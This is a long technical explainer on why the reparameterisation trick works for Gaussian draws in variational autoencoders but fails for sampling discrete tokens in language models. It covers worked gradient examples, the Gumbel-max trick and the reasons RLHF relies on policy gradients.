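# Why the reparameterisation trick does not work for sampling text from a language model

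## Two models that learn from their own random samples

The reparameterisation trick computes gradients in a neural network that contains a random step. It rewrites a random draw as a fixed function of the network's parameters and of noise whose distribution does not depend on them, so that the ordinary rules of calculus apply to the draw. Its best-known use is in variational autoencoders, which compress data such as images into a few random numbers and reconstruct the data from them. Language models also contain a random step, since they produce text by drawing one word or part of a word after another, and one common stage of their training scores text that the model has produced. At that stage developers usually use reinforcement learning instead of the reparameterisation trick. The explanation starts from the fact that a variational autoencoder draws real numbers, while a language model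 draws items from a finite list.

### Gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights and written collectively as θ. Training either lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does, or raises an objective, a number that measures how well it does. The gradient is the list of that number's derivatives, one for each parameter, and each derivative is the rate at which the number changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

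Backpropagation efficiently computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to all the parameters in one backward pass. A network is a chain of simple operations, and backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss backwards, multiplying the operations' derivatives until it reaches the parameters. For this to be enough, the loss must be a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters, according to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, a 2015 paper on losses that involve random variables. A network that draws a random number while computing its loss does not meet that condition as it stands.

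### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from the code. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational version, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. This is usually a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, and the encoder outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. The program then draws the code z at random from that Gaussian. z is called a latent variable because it is part of the model but does not appear in the data. The decoder takes z and outputs a distribution over images. For black-and-white images, for example, it outputs one probability for each pixel.

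The training objective for a single image has two terms:

E[log p(image | z)] − KL(q(z | image) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | image) is the encoder's Gaussian, and E is the average over codes z drawn from it. The first term is high when the decoder, given a typical z, assigns a high probability to the original image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The prior p(z) is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the second term penalises the encoder when its distribution of codes differs from the prior.

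*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that this combination never exceeds the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the image, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It also shows that the shortfall is exactly the divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the true distribution of codes for that image. Raising the ELBO therefore tends to make the model better at generating data and also pulls the encoder towards the correct distribution of codes.

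When both distributions in the KL term are Gaussian, the term has an exact formula in μ and σ and needs no sampling. The reconstruction term has no such formula because it averages a quantity computed by a neural network, so the program has to estimate it from random draws. In their 2013 experiments, Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough as long as each update used a large enough batch, such as 100 images.

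### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, it represents the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of three tokens:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Longer texts add further factors of the same kind. To compute one of these factors the model first looks up an embedding for every token so far, that is, a vector of learned numbers which stands for the token inside the network. The network's layers transform these vectors, and a final linear layer maps the result to one real-valued score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

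pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. These probabilities change smoothly with the logits.

The program now draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds its embedding back in as input for the next step. It goes on like this until it draws a special token that marks the end. Such a procedure is autoregressive, meaning that each prediction depends on the earlier items in the sequence. Only the chosen token goes back in. If the 9% token happens to come up, the next step starts from its embedding alone, and the other 91% of the probability has no further influence on that response. (A response is the whole sequence that the model samples for one prompt.)

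After pretraining, the long first phase of training on existing text, a model is good at continuing documents but often poor at answering people. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

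### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the techniques behind that change. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented the InstructGPT models, describes three steps. The first is to fine-tune a pretrained model on examples. The second is to train another network, the reward model, to predict which of several outputs human labellers would prefer. Given a prompt and a complete response, the reward model outputs a single number as a score. In the third step, the language model samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights to raise the average score. A KL penalty usually keeps the model close to a frozen reference copy of itself, because the score only approximates what people want. Labellers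 preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. RLHF is no longer the only method used after pretraining. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

### The gradient of an average

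Leave the KL terms aside for a moment, and the two models pose the same mathematical problem. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, write it in a general form:

F(θ) = E[f(x)], where x has the distribution p(x; θ)

The task is to find ∇θ F(θ), the gradient of this average with respect to θ. In the variational autoencoder, x is the code z, f is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, and θ is the set of encoder weights. In RLHF, x is a response, f is the reward model's score, and θ is the set of language-model weights. The problem is older than either model and arises well beyond machine learning. Mohamed and colleagues trace it through the pricing of financial options and the study of queues, but their survey covers only distributions over continuous quantities, which excludes the distribution over tokens.

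The gradient does exist in the language-model case, because the average score is the sum of every possible response's probability times its score, and the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. But the sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Training therefore has to use a handful of samples, and the difficulty is estimating the gradient from them.

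Drawing a sample, evaluating f on it and differentiating the result does not give the derivative of the average of f, because it treats the sample as fixed and ignores how θ affects the draw. For example, let x be a Gaussian draw with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and let f(x) = x². The average of f is θ² + 1, so its derivative is 2θ, which equals 6 when θ is 3. If a draw at θ = 3 comes out as 3.4, then f is 11.56, a constant whose derivative with respect to θ is zero. Every other draw also gives zero, so averaging over more draws does not recover the effect of θ, which is that a larger θ would have produced larger draws.

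The same thing happens with text. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability θ and "no" otherwise, and the reward model gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0. The average score is θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is 1. But each answer scores either 0 or 1, and neither score changes when θ does.

The product rule locates the missing part. If f itself may also contain θ, and x takes finitely many values, then

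∇θ E[f(x; θ)] = Σ f(x; θ) ∇θ p(x; θ) + Σ p(x; θ) ∇θ f(x; θ)

where both sums run over all values of x. (For a continuous x, integrals take the place of the sums.) The second sum is the average of what one gets by differentiating f at fixed samples. The first sum comes from the change in the probabilities, and the obvious attempt leaves it out.

Sometimes this does no harm. As Kingma and Welling point out in their 2019 introduction, the decoder's weights do not affect which z the encoder draws, so for those weights the first sum is zero and ordinary backpropagation gives a correct estimate. The encoder's weights, however, determine the distribution of z, and once z is fixed the reconstruction term does not contain them. An encoder trained by the obvious attempt would therefore receive a gradient only from the KL term. That term pushes the Gaussian for every image towards the same prior, and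 a code with the same distribution for every image carries no information about the image.

The reward term in RLHF has the same problem. The reward model's weights are frozen and its score for a given response does not contain θ, so all of the gradient is in the first sum. In the 2013 paper, Kingma and Welling called the encoder's gradient "a bit problematic" and avoided the problem by writing the draw as μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian. RLHF commonly uses policy gradients instead, which estimate the first sum from samples and their scores.

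### Why pretraining avoids the problem

Pretraining also uses next-token probabilities and a softmax, but plain backpropagation works there because pretraining scores existing text and doesn't sample from the model. At each position in a document, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token actually there. The context for the next position also comes from the document, regardless of what the model would have sampled.

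In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, suppose the document continues with the second token. The loss is −log 0.245, or about 1.41. Its derivatives with respect to the three logits are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, so a gradient descent step raises the second logit and lowers the other two. Every operation from the weights to the loss is smooth. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on example answers, as Lambert notes, so it needs no gradient through sampling either.

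Pretraining still involves some randomness, because each update uses a random batch of documents. But the choice of documents does not depend on θ, so the first sum in the product rule is zero, and the gradient on a random batch equals, on average, the gradient on the whole collection. A random step complicates the gradient calculation only when the step's distribution depends on the parameters being trained.

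### Bias and variance

A gradient computed from random samples is an estimate that varies with the samples drawn. Its bias and variance both matter for training. The bias is the difference between the estimate's average over all possible samples and the true gradient. The variance measures how widely individual estimates spread around that average.

Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimates because they make it possible to guarantee that stochastic optimisation will converge, though they acknowledge that biased estimates are sometimes useful if handled with more care. Low variance also helps in practice because it permits larger steps, which can shorten training. However, an estimate with low variance can still have a large bias. In the Gaussian example above, the obvious attempt always returns zero, so its variance is zero, but its bias is as large as the gradient itself.

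Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance by N but does not change the bias. In a variational autoencoder, an extra sample requires one more draw of z and one more pass through the decoder, which takes fairly little compute. In a language model, it requires generating another whole response, token by token, and scoring it with the reward model.

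## How reparameterisation makes a Gaussian draw differentiable

To draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a program can first draw ε from the standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then compute

z = μ + σε

Multiplying by σ stretches the standard bell curve and adding μ shifts it, so z has exactly the required distribution. All the randomness is now in ε, whose distribution doesn't depend on μ or σ. Once the program has drawn ε, z is an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ.

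### From the draw to the gradient

The aim is still the gradient of an average, E[f(z)], with respect to μ and σ. The first step moves the average from z onto ε:

E[f(z)] = E[f(μ + σε)]

The left side averages over Gaussian draws of z, and the right side averages over standard Gaussian draws of ε. The two averages are equal because z lands in any small interval exactly when ε lands in the matching interval, so the two events have the same probability. Kingma and Welling gave this proof of their method in 2013.

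The second step takes the gradient inside the average. Written as an integral, the right-hand side is ∫ p(ε) f(μ + σε) dε. Since p(ε) does not contain μ or σ, the product rule's part from the changing probabilities is zero, and the part from the changing function is the whole gradient:

∇ E[f(μ + σε)] = E[∇ f(μ + σε)]

The chain rule finishes the calculation. If μ rises by a small amount, z rises by the same amount. If σ rises by a small amount, z moves by ε times that amount, which is upwards for a draw above the mean and downwards for a draw below it. Therefore

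∂E[f(z)]/∂μ = E[f′(z)]

∂E[f(z)]/∂σ = E[f′(z) ε]

The quantities inside the averages on the right are the pathwise gradient for a single draw. Their average over ε is the true gradient, so the estimate is unbiased. In the earlier example with mean 3, standard deviation 1 and f(x) = x², treating the draw 3.4 as fixed gave a gradient of zero. Reparameterisation writes the same draw as 3 + 0.4 and gives 2 × 3.4 = 6.8. Over many draws, these estimates average to the correct value of 6.

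### An example with numbers

Let f(z) = z² and set μ = σ = 1. The average of z² is μ² + σ², so its derivatives, 2μ and 2σ, both equal 2. Since f′(z) = 2z and z = 1 + ε, a single draw gives the estimate 2 + 2ε for μ and (2 + 2ε)ε for σ. Five values of ε give the following results.

| ε | z | Estimate for μ | Estimate for σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
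| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

These five values have mean 0 and mean square 1, like the noise itself, and each column of estimates averages exactly 2. Single estimates vary a good deal. The estimate for μ has variance 4, so its standard deviation is as large as the gradient, and it has the wrong sign whenever ε is below −1, which happens in about 16% of draws. For σ the variance is 12. Averaging 100 draws brings the variance for μ down to 0.04. (On the same problem the score-function estimator, which reinforcement learning uses, has a variance of 30 for μ.)

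The noise in the pathwise gradient depends on how steep f is. If the slope of f never exceeds L, the estimate for μ can't exceed L either, and its variance is at most L². Mohamed and colleagues point out that such a bound does not grow with the number of parameters, which matters for networks with millions of them. A steep or rapidly varying f can still make the estimate poor. For example, they plot cos(kz), whose slope can be as large as k. With k = 5 and μ = σ = 1, the true gradient in μ is only about 0.00002, because the peaks and troughs of the cosine almost cancel in the average. The one-draw estimate is unbiased but has a variance of about 12.5, so it would take an enormous number of draws to distinguish the gradient from the noise.

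### The backward pass through a variational autoencoder

In a variational autoencoder, f(z) is the decoder's log-probability for the original image. The encoder outputs μ and log σ, and the program exponentiates log σ so that σ is always positive. It then draws ε and passes z = μ + σε to the decoder. Backpropagation treats ε as a constant, like the pixels of the image. Kingma and Welling call this externalising the randomness in their 2019 introduction, because ε enters the network from outside. Every step between the encoder's weights and the loss is then differentiable.

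Backpropagation starts at the log-probability of the image and works back through the decoder, computing the gradients for the decoder's weights and then g, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to z. Without reparameterisation it would have to stop there. The formula z = μ + σε lets it continue to μ and σ. The derivative with respect to μ is g, and the derivative with respect to σ is gε. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule through the encoder's layers to compute the gradients for the encoder's weights.

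For example, suppose the code has a single coordinate, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The program draws ε = 1.2, so z = 1.1. If g = −0.8, a slightly smaller z would have made the original image more probable. The derivative for μ is then −0.8, and the derivative for σ is −0.8 × 1.2 = −0.96. Since the encoder outputs log σ, the chain rule gives a derivative for log σ of −0.96 × 0.5 = −0.48. The derivatives are negative because a lower mean or a narrower spread would have reduced z.

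The KL term of the objective does not depend on the draw. For one coordinate it contributes −μ to the derivative for μ and 1 − σ² to the derivative for log σ, which here are −0.5 and 0.75. Adding the reconstruction term's derivatives gives totals of −1.3 and 0.27. Training raises this objective, so the update lowers μ and slightly raises σ. σ rises because, for this draw, the pull towards the prior's standard deviation of 1 outweighs the reconstruction term. The next time the program processes the same image, it draws a new ε and gets a different estimate.

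Real codes have many coordinates, each with its own ε, and the decoder's backward pass returns one derivative for each coordinate. Backpropagation through the encoder then sums the contributions of these derivatives to the gradient of each encoder weight. One draw of the code and one backward pass therefore give a gradient estimate for all the weights of both networks.

### The conditions and what each one does

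The derivation relies on four conditions, and they do different jobs.

The distribution of the noise must not depend on the parameters, so that the probability part of the product rule vanishes. Without this condition, one could call z itself the noise and use the formula z = z, and the trick would achieve nothing. The sample would have a derivative of zero, and the whole gradient would still be in the probabilities.

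For a fixed value of the noise, the sample must change continuously and differentiably with the parameters. The function that maps the noise and parameters to the sample is called the sample path, and its derivatives with respect to the parameters are the factors 1 and ε. A token drawn from a vocabulary breaks the continuity condition because, as a parameter changes, it stays the same and then jumps to another value. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the calculation leaves out the effect of the jump.

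The function f must be differentiable too, since the estimate multiplies the movement of the sample by f′(z). If f(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability that z is positive. When μ = σ = 1, that probability is 84% and rises at a rate of 0.24 per unit of μ. But f is flat on both sides of zero, so every draw gives an estimate of 0. A kink doesn't cause this problem. The function |z| has no derivative at zero, but it doesn't jump there, and a Gaussian draw lands exactly on zero with probability 0. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) requires f applied to the sample path to be differentiable "almost everywhere". The step function meets this condition but still gives the wrong estimate, so the requirement has to include continuity.

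Finally, the gradient of the average must equal the average of the gradients. The two differ for the step function, and they can also differ for a smooth f that grows too fast. For example, the average of exp(z²/4) is finite only while σ² is below 2. Otherwise there is no finite average to differentiate, but each draw still returns a finite derivative, and nothing in the program's output shows that the estimate is meaningless. A standard sufficient condition is that, for all parameter values near the current one, the size of the derivative stays below some function of ε with a finite average. Variational autoencoders usually meet this condition because a decoder's log-probability grows slowly compared with how fast Gaussian tails shrink.

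### Origins in operations research

The method is about thirty years older than the variational autoencoder. Mohamed and colleagues trace it to a 1983 paper by Ho and Cao, who called it infinitesimal perturbation analysis. Operations researchers simulated systems such as queues and wanted to know how changing the system would affect an average outcome.

A queue with one server shows how this works. Let Lₜ be the total time that customer t spends waiting and being served, xₜ the service time, and aₜ the time since the previous customer arrived. Then

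Lₜ = xₜ + max(Lₜ₋₁ − aₜ, 0)

The service time is xₜ = θεₜ, where θ is the mean service time and εₜ is random noise with mean 1. The derivative of Lₜ with respect to θ is εₜ if the server was free when customer t arrived, and εₜ plus the derivative of Lₜ₋₁ if the previous customer was still there. One run of the simulation therefore gives both the delays and their derivatives, without a second run at a slightly different θ. The maximum in the formula has a kink but no jump, so it causes no difficulty.

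Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, credit the formula for the derivative with respect to the Gaussian mean to a 1964 theorem of Bonnet. For the variance, they cite a 1958 theorem of Price, which states that the derivative of E[f(z)] with respect to σ² is half the average of f″(z). In the z² example f″ is always 2, so Price's formula gives the exact answer from any draw. For a code with K coordinates, however, it requires a full matrix of second derivatives, which Rezende and colleagues say takes computation of order K³. They chose to differentiate μ + Rε instead, where the matrix R replaces σ and allows the coordinates to be correlated. That estimate varies more, but the computation grows only as K².

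Rezende and colleagues called their method stochastic backpropagation. Kingma and Welling had published theirs shortly before, and their name for it, the reparameterisation trick, lasted. According to the 2014 paper, the two groups developed the idea simultaneously. They mainly added to the older work by using it inside neural networks. Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih write in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2018) that operations researchers had applied these gradients only to distributions of a single variable and to simple calculations that did not need backpropagation.

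### Other continuous distributions

The same derivation works for any family of distributions whose members are shifted and stretched copies of one standard distribution, because a draw from any member can be written as "location plus scale times noise". Kingma and Welling list the Laplace, logistic, Student's t and uniform distributions, among others. Applying another smooth function to the result gives further distributions. For example, the exponential of a Gaussian draw is a log-normal draw.

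A more general method uses the cumulative distribution function F(z), the probability that a draw is no greater than z. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, the value of z at which F(z) = u has the required distribution. For an exponential distribution with rate λ, F(z) = 1 − exp(−λz), and solving for z gives

z = −log(1 − u)/λ

With u fixed, the derivative of z with respect to λ is −z/λ. As a check, take f(z) = z. The average of z is 1/λ, so the true gradient is −1/λ², which is also the average of −z/λ.

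The gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers with an adjustable shape, is harder. Neither its F nor the inverse of F has a simple formula. Kingma and Welling suggested building a gamma draw by adding up exponential draws, but this works only for whole-number shapes and gives no derivative with respect to the shape, since the number of terms can't change smoothly. Programs usually sample the gamma by rejection, proposing random candidates and discarding some. A tiny change in the shape can turn an accepted candidate into a rejected one, which makes the result jump.

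Implicit reparameterisation gets round this by separating the derivative from the sampling. Whatever procedure produced z, it satisfies F(z; θ) = u for some u. Holding u fixed and differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

∂F/∂θ + p(z; θ) · dz/dθ = 0

because the derivative of F with respect to z is the density p. Hence

dz/dθ = −(∂F/∂θ) / p(z; θ)

The formula requires the derivative of F, but not of its inverse. For the exponential distribution, ∂F/∂λ is z exp(−λz) and the density is λ exp(−λz), so the formula gives −z/λ again. For the gamma distribution, Figurnov and colleagues applied automatic differentiation to an existing numerical routine for F, which took roughly twice the computation of running the routine. In single precision, the average error was about 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 2 × 10⁻³ for a simple finite difference. They also used the method to train variational autoencoders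 with gamma, beta and von Mises (a distribution over angles) codes.

The gamma example shows that the sampling program need not itself follow a smooth path, as long as a smooth path exists for the same distribution. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, put all these cases into one formula:

∂E[f(z)]/∂θ = E[w(z) f′(z)]

The weight w(z) is the rate at which a draw at z moves as the parameter changes. It is 1 for the mean of a Gaussian, (z − μ)/σ for its standard deviation and −z/λ for the rate of an exponential. In each case, one weight works for every suitably smooth f. He and Wu prove that no such weight exists for common discrete distributions.

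## Why the same step fails for a token

A few lines of code can reparameterise a token, if "reparameterise" means writing the draw as a fixed function of the parameters and independent noise. Yet a common explanation of the difficulty with text is that nobody can reparameterise a draw from a finite list. *Gradient-based Optimization for Discrete Distributions*, a set of course slides (Li, 2019), states that "There is no simple way to reparameterize discrete RVs" (random variables), but the same slide then introduces the Gumbel-max trick, which is a simple way to do it. The statement is true only if "reparameterise" means rewriting the draw with a useful derivative.

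The easiest way to rewrite token sampling is to use one uniform random number u between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give three tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The program picks the first token if u is below 0.665, the second if u is between 0.665 and 0.910, and the third otherwise. The distribution of u does not depend on the logits, which only set the cut-off points. The exponential draws were also computed from a uniform number, but they were a smooth function of u, whereas the token is a step function of u.

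### The Gumbel-max trick

The Gumbel-max trick simply adds the noise to the logits. For each token i in the vocabulary, the program draws its own uniform number uᵢ and converts it into a draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right:

Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

It then picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + Gᵢ using the argmax, which returns the position of the largest value in a list.

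This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, connect it to a race between random arrival times, which gives a short proof. Suppose each token has an alarm that rings at time Tᵢ = Xᵢ/rᵢ, where rᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) and Xᵢ = −log uᵢ is a standard exponential draw. The probability that alarm i is still silent at time t is exp(−rᵢt). For alarm i to ring first, it must ring at some time t while all the others are silent, and the probability of this is

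∫₀^∞ rᵢ exp(−rᵢt) · Πⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−rⱼt) dt = rᵢ ∫₀^∞ exp(−Rt) dt = rᵢ/R

where R is the sum of all the rates rⱼ. Since rᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ), the result is the softmax probability of token i. In Huijben and colleagues' illustration, 8 students and 2 professors arrive at a poster per hour on average, so the first person to arrive is a student with probability 0.8.

Taking minus the logarithm of each time turns the race into Gumbel-max:

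−log Tᵢ = log rᵢ − log Xᵢ = ℓᵢ + Gᵢ

Taking the negative logarithm of the times reverses their order, so the token with the earliest time has the largest ℓᵢ + Gᵢ.

Gumbel-max therefore meets the first condition for the pathwise gradient, because the distribution of its noise does not depend on the parameters. But it fails the continuity condition, because the sample does not change continuously with the parameters when the noise is fixed.

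With the logits 2, 1 and 0 again, and Gumbel draws of −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, the sums are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the program picks the second token. If the first logit rises while the noise stays fixed, the program keeps picking the second token until that logit reaches about 2.69. The choice then jumps to the first token and stays there however much further the logit rises. The derivative of the choice with respect to the first logit is therefore zero on both sides of the jump. The derivative does not exist at the jump itself, but an exact tie between two sums has probability zero.

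The sums are smooth in the logits. If the model passed them to its next step, backpropagation would work as it does in a variational autoencoder. Instead, the model uses only the position of the largest sum to look up an embedding, and small changes in the logits leave that embedding the same. The chain rule therefore multiplies any gradient from the reward by zero at the argmax.

### Two tokens and one parameter

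The smallest possible example shows where the missing gradient is. Suppose a model produces one of two tokens, A with reward 1 or B with reward 0. The logit of A is θ and the logit of B is 0, so the probability of A is the sigmoid function of θ:

p(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ))

The average reward equals p(A). *Reparameterization and discrete coupling*, a set of notes on training with discrete variables, gives the exact gradient for any two rewards as their difference times the slope of the sigmoid, p(A)(1 − p(A)). Here the rewards differ by 1, and at θ = 0 both tokens have probability 0.5, so the true gradient is 0.25.

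With Gumbel-max, the program picks A if θ + G_A is greater than G_B. The difference ε = G_A − G_B has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid. The rule therefore becomes:

pick A if θ + ε > 0, and B otherwise

At θ = 0, a draw of ε = 0.7 gives A and a reward of 1. A slightly larger or smaller θ still gives A, so the derivative of the reward is zero. A draw of ε = −0.7 gives B, and a small change in θ makes no difference. The derivative is zero for every value of ε except 0, so its average over ε is also zero, but the derivative of the average reward is 0.25.

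The discrepancy shows up when θ moves from 0 to 0.1 and the noise stays the same. Draws with ε between −0.1 and 0 now give A instead of B. They make up about 2.5% of all draws, and the reward for each rises by 1. The other 97.5% do not change. The average reward therefore rises by about 0.025, or 0.25 per unit of θ, and this gradient comes entirely from the draws that switched from B to A.

Smaller steps give the same result:

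| Step in θ | Share of draws that flip | Reward change ÷ step, for a flipped draw | Average over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 1 | 0.231 |
| 0.1 | 2.50% | 10 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.250% | 100 | 0.250 |
| 0.001 | 0.0250% | 1,000 | 0.250 |

As the step shrinks, fewer draws flip, but each flipped draw contributes more after division by the step, so the average stays at 0.25. The pathwise gradient reverses the order, shrinking the step to zero for each fixed ε before averaging over draws. Once the step is smaller than the distance from ε to the boundary, that draw no longer flips and contributes zero. This happens for every draw, so the average is zero too.

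*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes how a slight change in a parameter moves every draw slightly if the distribution is continuous, but moves a very small share of the draws by a finite amount if it is discrete. The limit and the average can be exchanged if the change in the draw divided by the step is bounded by a function of the noise that has a finite average. For the mean of a Gaussian, this quotient is always 1. In the two-token example, a draw at ε = −x flips as soon as the step exceeds x, and the quotient is then almost 1/x. The density of the noise is about 0.25 near x = 0, so the average of 1/x there is infinite and no suitable bound exists.

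A small but finite step could be used instead of the limit. With a step of 0.01 and the same noise for both values of θ, each pair of runs gives an estimate of 100 with probability 0.0025 and 0 otherwise. The average is almost exactly right, but the variance is about 25 and grows tenfold each time the step is made ten times smaller. With independent noise for the two runs, the variance is about 5,000. The method would also need a separate run for each parameter.

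### What automatic differentiation software returns

To run backpropagation, automatic differentiation software records the operations in a program and applies the chain rule to them. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the function that samples a token returns its index as an integer. Integers cannot have gradients, so the record of differentiable operations stops at the sampled token. If the loss depends on the parameters only through that token, backpropagation fails with an error. If the loss also contains a term computed directly from the logits, such as a KL penalty, backpropagation runs without an error but returns a gradient that lacks the reward's contribution.

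In JAX, another widely used library, the standard function for sampling a category adds Gumbel noise to the logits and takes the argmax. JAX assigns the argmax a derivative of zero, so it returns a zero gradient without warning. PyTorch raises an error and JAX returns zero because, as calculated above, the sampled token has no useful derivative for a fixed value of the noise.

Arya and colleagues wrote in 2022 that mainstream frameworks did not support unbiased differentiation of programs with discrete randomness. They mention a specialised framework, Storchastic, that lets the user choose a gradient estimator for each random step, but its running time generally grows exponentially with the length of the longest chain of random steps. A 100-token response is a chain of 100 such steps.

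### Why a different rewriting does not help

The usual sampling program for the gamma distribution jumped, but the distribution also had a smooth path whose derivative implicit reparameterisation could use. This raises the question of whether a cleverer rewriting could provide a smooth path for tokens too.

If the noise is held fixed, a token cannot change continuously from one value to another as θ changes, because the vocabulary has no values in between. A token that depends continuously on θ must therefore be the same for every θ. If this were true for every value of the noise, the token probabilities could not depend on θ. In a language model they do, so for some values of the noise the token must jump as θ changes.

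He and Wu's result on estimators of the form w(z) f′(z) is stronger because it does not assume that the estimate comes from a path. The weight w can depend on z and θ in any way. He and Wu prove that no weight makes the estimator unbiased for every smooth f when the distribution is over fixed, separate numbers and the probability of at least one isolated outcome z₀ changes with θ.

To prove this, let f be a smooth bump that rises to 1 at z₀ and falls back to zero before it reaches any other possible outcome. Its slope is zero at z₀, which is the top of the bump, and at every other outcome, where f is flat. The estimator w(z) f′(z) is therefore zero for every outcome, whatever the weight. But f equals 1 at z₀ and 0 at all other outcomes, so its average is the probability of z₀, which changes with θ. The true gradient is therefore not zero, and the estimator is wrong.

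In the two-token example, we can represent B by the number 0 and A by the number 1. The four functions in the table below all give B a reward of 0 and A a reward of 1. The model never produces any other number, so the true gradient at θ = 0 is 0.25 for all four. The fourth column gives the average of w(z) f′(z) when w is 0.25 for both tokens, the value that gives the correct gradient when f is a straight line.

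| Reward function f(x) | Slope at B | Slope at A | Average estimate | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x² | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x³ | 0 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 3x² − 2x³ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last function is flat at both tokens, so multiplying its slopes by any weight gives zero. The gradient depends only on the difference between the tokens' rewards, but the slope at a token depends on the function's values at nearby points, which the model never samples.

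The same problem arises with embeddings. A reward model is a smooth function of its input embedding vectors, so its score has a gradient at the embedding of the chosen token. That gradient measures how the score would change if the vector moved slightly, to a point that is not the embedding of any token. How well it predicts the score of a different token depends on the reward model. He and Wu state their theorem for single numbers, but one can build a bump around a point in a space of any dimension, so the argument also applies to embeddings.

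The theorem rules out only estimators that both use f solely through its slope at the sampled outcome and are unbiased for all smooth f. He and Wu relax the second condition, and their own estimators are unbiased for polynomials up to a chosen degree. In the table, the constant weight of 0.25 is correct for the straight line and the square, and first fails at the cube. He and Wu also bound the bias for other smooth functions, and the bound is small when a low-degree polynomial fits the function well.

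Other estimators keep the guarantee for every f and use its values. The score-function estimator in reinforcement learning uses the value of f at the sampled outcome. It is also possible to compare that value with the value at a different outcome. For example, a Poisson distribution gives probabilities to the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and has an average λ. He and Wu quote the identity

∂E[f(Z)]/∂(log λ) = λ E[f(Z + 1) − f(Z)]

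It contains no slope, and f does not need a value between whole numbers. However, each draw requires a second evaluation of f.

### Computing the missing jump term

If the pathwise gradient omits the jumps, one can compute their contribution separately and add it. With a single noise variable and a single boundary, this contribution is the product of the size of the jump in f, the density of the noise at the boundary, and the speed at which the boundary moves as θ changes. In the two-token example, the jump is 1, the logistic density at zero is 0.25 and the speed is 1, so the contribution is 0.25. The same correction works for the earlier Gaussian example, in which f was 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. With μ = σ = 1, the density of z at zero is 0.24, which is the rate that the pathwise gradient missed.

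Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, prove the general version for variational objectives such as the ELBO. They study models whose density jumps at certain boundaries, such as those created by an "if" statement in a program. The gradient is the sum of the ordinary reparameterised gradient inside each region and an integral over the boundaries between regions. Lee and colleagues give a counterexample showing that leaving out the boundary integral can give the wrong gradient, even though the boundaries have zero volume.

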